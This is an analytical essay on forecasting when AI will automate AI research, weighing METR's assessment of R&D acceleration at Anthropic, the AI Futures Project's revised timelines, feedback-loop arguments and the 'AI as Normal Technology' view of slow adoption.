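By August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought its use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead write that they don't know which horizon corresponds to AC, or even whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. They also began extrapolating coding uplift and revenue.

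Uplift is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that the AI gives no help, so the forecasters extend the quantity (uplift − 1), which starts at zero. The same formula then applies:

t = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is log₂(19 / 1), or 4.25, doublings. These take 21 months and put AC in May 2028.

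The doubling time comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift. Their answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus one) rose from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo raised it to 5 out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time.

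Exaggeration distorts the starting value more. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, AC arrives in May 2029 if present uplift is 1.2 and in September 2027 if it is 4, the figure from Anthropic's survey. The required level matters much less, since raising it from 20 to the full model's 32 adds under four months. Uplift therefore has an advantage over the time horizon, where the required level is the main unknown, but estimates of its present value are much less reliable.

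Revenue, by contrast, is easy to measure, and it has grown fast. Anthropic's has multiplied about tenfold each year, into the tens of billions of dollars. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers sign up, so it is weak evidence of whether an AI could replace an AI company's own engineers.

All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which the forecasters found "somewhat encouraging". The agreement is only mildly encouraging, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and already knew the first one's prediction when they built the others. They also disagreed after weighting the three methods. Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. The team assumed that companies move as fast as is technically feasible, and revised these dates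 again in November 2026.

### Why people extend trends too timidly

Most people who continue a growing series by eye guess far too low, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. Take the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, each about 2.7 times the one before. Five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend such series from numbers and from graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below 10% of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience of growing quantities.

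The same mistake is easy to make with a benchmark. Suppose an AI's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 10% after another year and a half, but the score will be 32% if it keeps doubling. Todd, who underestimated AI's scores in early 2025, says he hadn't fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. This rule only works for low scores, because a score of 60% can't double. For high scores it is better to track the failure rate. Going from 80% to 90% halves it, so that gain is comparable to going from 10% to 20%.

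Experienced forecasters who understand exponentials can still be too cautious, usually because they are unsure which trend to extend. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, faced the same choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours in case the faster rate continued, and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). November's result of about a work-week is close to her 40-hour threshold.

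Averaging two trends is sensible when either might be right, and bolder forecasts have also failed. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, because companies were spending so much more on training, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without the very large jump that had seemed possible. Simple extrapolation has done about as well as human forecasters, which is a reason to start from the trend and require evidence before departing from it in either direction.

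### When a trend should bend

A trend should slow down when whatever drives it runs out. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an article from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and linked the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. Companies had spent little on this at first, so they could multiply the spending very quickly. Once it takes up a large share of their computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total. The article therefore predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. November's doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then. The argument still holds, since no company can raise one part of its budget faster than the whole indefinitely, but the timing of the slowdown was harder to predict than the slowdown itself.

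The existing data can't show when growth will slow, either. Growth that eventually levels off follows an S-shaped curve, and the first half of that curve looks just like an exponential. METR doesn't fit such curves because, without any sign of slowing, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

A test can also make a trend bend when AI progress hasn't slowed, because gains have to shrink as scores near 100%. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, which no longer separates the best models because they answer nearly everything correctly. On its harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, the best score was 13.4% when the test started in early 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%. Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but they become unreliable when an AI can do nearly all the tasks, which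 is why the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends of that interval are more than 14 months apart in the simple formula with a four-month doubling time.

A test can also hide a change in the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, and companies were training their models on those skills. The article argues that the horizon could keep doubling on these tasks while progress on other work was much slower, though it doesn't accuse anyone of cheating.

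METR's researchers tested this in November by adding work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth building or testing is part of an engineer's job and a larger part of a researcher's. If that skill improves slowly, an AI could pass the one-work-year mark on METR's tasks while AC is still years away.

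Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most detailed case that this is already happening. He compares forecasts with figures OpenAI and Google published on how well AI performs their own internal work. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, he estimated the leading 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours for September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

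A 133-fold gap is seven doublings, so even if the internal horizon also doubled every four months, it would be 28 months behind. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This matters more than the gap itself, because slower growth makes every future doubling take longer. However, four months is a short period to measure a trend, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks of a given length are impossible, no AI can reach 80% on them.

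Naam's figures can't simply replace METR's in the formula. Lifland set his original requirement as high as ten years partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. A forecaster who starts from 12 minutes of real work and still requires ten years would count that difference twice.

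## When AI speeds up AI research

In AI 2027, AI progress accelerates because each model helps to build the next, which raises the speed of algorithmic progress from 1.5 times normal to about fifty times. Extending past trends doesn't explain this acceleration. If the feedback between models is weak in reality, most of the story's claims for 2025 and 2026 could come true and superintelligence could still be decades away.

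A defender of the AI 2027 scenario lays out the argument on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models. Companies have a fair chance, above 20% or so, of building AI within a few years that can do all the engineering in AI research. Without AI's help, people would then need perhaps five more years to build AI that can also do the rest of the research. AI 2027 allows only six months for this stage, from March to September 2027, so the AI helping them would have to speed up the work about tenfold on average.

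### Why a large gain shrinks

Better AI speeds up AI research through a feedback loop. It makes researchers more productive, but they also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods. Better methods and larger training runs then produce better AI. AI helps with only part of the work at each stage, so the gain shrinks from one stage to the next.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, followed one gain through the first two stages, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute. He started from Anthropic's figure that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI gave no help with the other half. He then applied the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use for work that needs several inputs. The exponents here are the shares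 of time:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of thinking, and nobody knows how far that is true. Kwa found that this uncertainty hardly affects researcher uplift, which stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 in the two cases he compared. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, researchers will have spent less of their time coding, so they must have coded about 23 times faster per hour to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute for thinking, they will have spent more of their time coding, and need only have coded about five times faster.

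For the experiments, Kwa borrowed a formula from Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. If computing power doesn't change:

research speed = 2.8^0.55 × 1^0.45 ≈ 1.8

By this formula, researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5 to double the speed of research.

Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) adds a third stage. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and faster researchers don't change that. Cotra estimated that better methods would have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, which fits if better methods accounted for between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. If they accounted for half, research at 1.8 times the old speed would make overall progress 1.4 times as fast (0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1).

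| Quantity | Multiple of its level without AI | Why the gain is smaller than in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged | 8 | |
| Researchers' output | 2.8 | Half of the job isn't coding |
| Speed of finding better methods | 1.8 | Experiments need computing power |
| Overall pace of AI progress | 1.4 | Larger training runs supply half of progress |

The eightfold figure is also doubtful. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. If that ratio is around 1.8 at Anthropic, Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift falls to about 2. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered with, such as one that diagrams how the tasks in a project depend on each other. On the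 other hand, AI surely helps with some of the work that isn't coding, and even a 1.3-fold gain there would raise the uplift from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settled on about 2.5 from coding alone.

More computing power lets researchers run more experiments. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies total research effort by about 1.6 a year even if the researchers get no faster. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so total effort has to grow just to keep progress steady.

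### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November and drew on much better information than line counts of code. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's systems.

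METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

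On a graph like this, a lasting acceleration is hard to tell from a single jump. A jump brings later milestones forward once, while a steeper slope keeps bringing them forward. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The scores of unreleased models rule that out. But a forum user who redrew the graph, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. In that case, the acceleration that matters for future dates is nearer 1.6 than 1.9.

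METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI still couldn't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers told METR of "signs of life".

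Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said it was removing information that could help its competitors. The full version wouldn't settle everything either, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

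Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what readers of public reports can miss. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate for a figure of 1.2.

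Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the earlier pace of progress. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

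METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work. Anthropic had money at stake too. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was about to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down. The index gives good public evidence that Anthropic is progressing faster than before, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the claim that AI has caused most of the change.

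### The forecast that followed

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Taking 80% of the measured gain gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). The same calculation gives 1.2 if the total acceleration is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3. With the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models, it gives 1.3.

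The team calculates that a 1.7-fold acceleration is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Earlier in the year, the team had estimated uplift at only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts. Their August model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 times or more in November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive on the team.

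All the forecasters now expect SAR, the AI that could replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, which would surpass top experts at virtually everything, arrives before 2028. They tried several methods:

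| Method | Predicted date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research work it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

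The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods depend on data about Anthropic, so an error in that data could shift several dates together. The last method is also sensitive to how fast the acceleration grew. When the forecasters kept only runs in which AI was also speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May, the dates became later.

When a model gives an event less than 4% and the event then seems to happen, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose that the 4% was sound, and that METR was ten times as likely to report a figure like this if AI-driven acceleration really was 1.7 or more than if it wasn't. (The "ten times" is invented.) The chance that it really was 1.7 or more would then be

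(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 1) ≈ 29%

Anyone who treats 1.7 as established has to reject the model's 4%. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong, though they couldn't reach firm conclusions about why. So there is little reason to trust the February 2027 date, which comes from the small minority of that model's runs that matched.

A week later, Mowshowitz took a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), putting the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Because a small error in measuring the acceleration can move the date a long way, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than only possible. His estimate seems easier to defend than a firm expectation of 2027, given how wide METR's range is.

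### How much faster researchers really work

If AI has nearly doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because the gain shrinks at every stage. Cotra estimates that their work must speed up about tenfold. She reasons that doubling overall progress requires better methods to arrive two or three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, which is four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy improvements sooner, so they need a bigger speedup to keep the new pace. She compares the tenfold speedup to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth far more than having ten times as many colleagues.

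Cotra noticed that Anthropic's staff report a similar uplift, of about 12 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doesn't believe that figure. He had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with his conclusions. The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which staff picked an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped them up. He suspects that asking for a multiple encourages big answers, because few people who say "12 times" would say that they had become 1,100% more productive.

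In his explainer, Tadepalli had used an uplift of 7, which in Greenblatt's model gives an overall speed-up of about 1.6. He calculated that a 7 would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. He thinks most of Anthropic's researchers would disagree. The 98% fits a rule in which a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. Under that rule, making everyone 7 times faster is worth as much as having 49 times as many people, so about one researcher in fifty with the AI could match the full team without it. Some researchers who disagree might be rejecting the square-root rule rather than the 7.

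OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of the older model GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, this implies an uplift of only about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of 1.10 to 1.12. But these answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and they come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher, but not by much.

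Neither survey is strong evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey at Anthropic and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and people's poor record of judging their own speed. In early 2025, experienced programmers in a METR experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Many developers avoided METR's follow-up study because they wouldn't work without AI, and METR had trouble measuring the hours of participants who ran several AI agents at once. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) therefore called the new data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers' refusal to work without AI at least suggests that they had come to value the tools.

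Tadepalli's other explanation for the acceleration is faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model would predict a 1.24-fold acceleration even if AI's help had not changed. Tadepalli thinks such growth is extremely likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power. He expects this growth to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does.

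His figures can explain only part of what METR found. Multiplying 1.24 by the roughly 1.11 from the OpenAI survey gives about 1.4, which happens to match METR's result for all developers' models but is well below the 1.9 for Anthropic alone. If computing power still contributes 1.24, reaching 1.9 would require a speed-up of about 1.5 from AI (1.9 / 1.24), which is closer to what Lifland and colleagues inferred than to what the OpenAI survey implies. So the dispute depends largely on which of the two slopes is right. The objection about computing power still matters for later dates, because spending on experiments, like spending on reinforcement learning, can't grow faster than the total budget for long.

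Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which had fallen behind but whose new Gemini models now do very well on benchmarks. If the best internal models gave their owners a large advantage in research, a company with weaker ones shouldn't have been able to catch up. He admits that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind, and a company can also catch up by copying ideas or spending more, so this argument is only suggestive.

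### From automated research to superintelligence

An AI that can do all of AI research won't necessarily produce one that surpasses experts in every field. Tadepalli's first objection to the November forecast is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that this automation will happen soon, but they think the later stages will depend on things that research alone can't provide, such as data about work outside computing. For them, METR's findings are no reason to move the date for TED-AI. Tadepalli says he hasn't thought enough about this dispute to take a side.

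Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that improvements in AI tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer, which underlies today's language models, to improve translation, but it also proved good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. AI research also has plenty of measurable goals to train on, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, expects AI researchers to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year. But he also says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems and still can't edit his videos, which is the kind of unevenness sceptics have in mind. He expects superintelligence by 2030, so his argument gives only limited support to a forecast for 2027.

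Even in AI research, progress might not keep accelerating after people have left the loop. Suppose that one step of progress leads, by improving the AI that does the research, to another *k* steps. Those lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + ... = 1 / (1 − k)

and the effect dies away. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, which is one simple way to picture an "intelligence explosion". In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In terms of this formula, *k* would now be between 0.1 and 0.2, and every step of progress would eventually bring at most a quarter of a step more.

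Naam wrote more than five weeks before METR's assessment came out, and part of his case was that AI progress showed no runaway acceleration. METR's result weakens that part but doesn't disprove his estimate, because a feedback loop that later fades could still double the pace once. Naam acknowledged that he might be the next forecaster to underestimate AI, and he called for better data.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, checked what METR's findings imply for each part of the loop. Better AI had raised research labour by more than he expected. Labour had also roughly doubled the pace of progress without running out of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strictest bottleneck theories but not a bottleneck that appears later. Research effort may also have produced slightly more progress than he thought. He therefore moved his date for automated research much earlier,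 but became only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. In a revised version six days later, he clarified that this took METR's report "at face value". His distinction is useful because METR's findings bear mostly on one of the November forecast's two milestones, SAR, and much less on the other, TED-AI.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts an earlier step. Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work AI does at each level of autonomy, and extending the chart's lines gives one of the late-2027 dates above. Narayanan objects that a company can delegate tasks to AI without automating the whole process, and that automating the whole process wouldn't necessarily speed up progress. Programmers at many companies already let AI write nearly all their code, but those companies still need them and release software only moderately faster. He expects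 people to keep hard-to-specify work, such as deciding what to do between tasks. The chart still showed no work at the highest level of autonomy. That is a good reason not to use the lines to predict when SAR will arrive, though the same caution would have applied to AI-written code at Anthropic in early 2025, when its share was in the low single digits.

### When the dates keep changing

Kokotajlo's medians have moved both earlier and later since he started work on the scenario. The milestones in the table differ, so not all the dates are directly comparable.

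| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | AC | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 |

In autumn 2025 a commenter, apparently from the team, told Lunt that "we actually all agree" that timelines are longer than 2027. A year later the team announced in a headline that the explosion would happen in 2027 after all. A casual reader might understandably stop paying attention after such a reversal.

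Forecasters should move their dates when they learn something, but a shift in the median can exaggerate how much they have changed their minds. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance by the end of 2027 and adds 6 percentage points for each later year, the median is the end of 2032. If new evidence raises the first figure by 15 points, to 35%, and the yearly increase stays the same, the median moves two and a half years earlier, to mid-2030.

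A revision is more trustworthy if the forecaster can explain what was wrong before. In December 2025 the team moved their dates later, largely because they had been too optimistic about AI's early help with research. Eleven months later they decided they had been too pessimistic about much the same thing. They published their reasons both times, but two reversals on the quantity that matters most to the forecast suggest that nobody yet knows how to estimate it well.

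Tadepalli's last objection is that people's reactions to METR's report are "suspiciously asymmetric". Forecasters can check themselves for this asymmetry before the evidence arrives. Suppose someone gives SAR a 30% chance in 2027 and thinks METR is equally likely to report a strong or a weak result. If a strong result would raise the chance to 45%, a weak one has to lower it to 15%. If a weak result would leave it at 30% instead, the starting estimate should have been higher.

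Mowshowitz instead criticizes forecasters for reacting too late. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier in April, August and November, and repeated changes in one direction can mean that a forecaster was too slow to respond each time. A forecaster who reacts to noise tends to make changes that cancel each other out. Three changes are too few to tell which happened here, especially since his dates had moved much later in the months before.

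The November revision shows some signs of haste. Lifland and colleagues said they wanted to publish quickly because the subject was urgent, and that their modelling might contain errors. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change. If the true acceleration is at the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution is only about 1.2 times, which is what Greenblatt had expected. A smaller revision in November and another after METR's next measurement would have been safer, but the warning would have come later if the 1.7 figure is right.

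The team publishes its old dates, inputs and mistakes, which makes it more credible than forecasters who quietly drop a failed prediction, but its dates are still imprecise. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved about two years earlier in the eight months or so to August 2026, so any date he gives now is likely to move by a year or more. Even at the end of 2027, it may still be unclear whether SAR has arrived, because that depends on what a company would choose to do with its own staff. Outsiders will probably need access like METR's to find out.

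## Why effects on work and politics keep a different schedule

A company could automate its own research in 2027 while hospitals, courts and schools changed little that year. AI 2027 puts all of these on one timeline, but it makes three kinds of claims. Some are about what AI can do, such as finishing a programming job that takes a person a week. Some are about how widely people use it. For example, according to *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40% of American employees say they use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. The rest are about what changes as a result, such as wages, unemployment or laws. These kinds of claims are easy to confuse, and many people mistook Amodei's prediction about code for one about jobs.

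### The steps from an ability to an effect

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that after diagnostic software matches doctors' accuracy in a research study, it often takes another three to five years before hospitals use it widely. Regulators have to approve the software, hospitals have to fit it into their routines, and doctors have to learn to use it. Programmers face fewer obstacles, and AI coding assistants became widespread among them within one to four years of release.

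An AI also has to be reliable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. His example of a long delay is the self-driving car, which took decades because the software had to learn from real driving, and companies could expand that driving only as fast as safety allowed.

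The need for funding can also delay adoption. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews about AI in critical infrastructure. One interviewee complains that an organisation with five-year planning cycles is "not nimble enough" to use an emerging technology. Another describes four-year regulatory cycles, in which a company that didn't anticipate an investment can miss its chance to make it. Meanwhile, some employees use their own AI subscriptions, a practice known as shadow AI, so use can spread years before an organisation officially adopts the technology.

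Even companies that want an AI tool take time to adopt it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei described what happens when a large company buys Claude Code. The purchase has to pass legal, security and compliance checks. Executives have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, explain it to people two levels below them, and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Start-ups and enthusiastic individual programmers adopt the same tool many months sooner.

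Habits can delay the use of a tool even when it is one click away. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The delay ended quickly because, after this redesign, users no longer had to change their habits.

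The longest delays come from reorganizing work around the new tool. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites electricity, which brought no measurable gain in productivity for decades. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

These delays can't simply be added up, because some of them overlap. A hospital can train its doctors while it waits for a regulator.

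### AI as Normal Technology

Such delays are the basis of *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known alternative to AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor published it with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027 appeared. They are less sceptical than the title suggests, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expect AI's effects to be profound but slow.

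"AI as Normal Technology" starts from the premise that AI helps or harms people when somebody uses it, not when a company develops it. This is true of medicine and law but less true of AI 2027, where the most important events happen inside OpenBrain, the company that builds the models. OpenBrain can use Agent-3 to develop Agent-4 without a regulator's approval or a customer.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path to an effect into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and then organisations, laws and customs adapt. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. *Lab vs. Life*, an article from Second Thoughts, adds that in this account AI improves through feedback between research and everyday use, whereas in AI 2027 superintelligence emerges in a laboratory in relative isolation.

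The conclusion depends mainly on the further premise that many of the speed limits are outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If so, transforming the economy will take decades however fast the models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They concede in their guide that the whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

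Most evidence about AI's abilities can't test this view. Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. Only the speed of AI's effects can test it. When the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. This forecast is hard to score because it doesn't specify how large a change would count against it.

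Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position on 10 November to announce a new research organisation, STABL. They make four claims:

- Advanced AI is a transformative technology that could bring broad benefits.
- Human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than AI's abilities will.
- Existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform.
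- Society needs many defences against AI's risks, and making the AI itself safe is only one of them.

Only the claim about pace matters for dates, but it has no date or threshold, so it would fail the tests that critics apply to AI 2027.

Kapoor and colleagues improve on the usual argument about delays. Many enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but ask how to make them faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations. Trials take years partly because of regulations, which people can change. A forecaster who treats today's delays as permanent is therefore also making a prediction that could be wrong.

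They say they take AI-driven AI research seriously but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. In their first test, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

### Whether AI could shorten the delays

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures give hospitals good reason to be cautious. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team's reply, argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. For example, Alexander, who is a doctor, and a growing number of his colleagues type treatment plans into a chatbot and ask what they have missed, mostly without involving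 their institutions.

The two teams disagree even about how much people use AI now. AI 2027 cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The figures are too far apart to measure the same thing, and each team chose the one that suited its argument. Similarly, 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

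The AI 2027 scenario requires only that AI companies, the government and the military adopt AI quickly. The scenario placed the US Defense Department's contracts with AI companies in late 2026. The department signed $800 million of contracts with four of them in mid-2025, though signing a contract is only the start of using AI.

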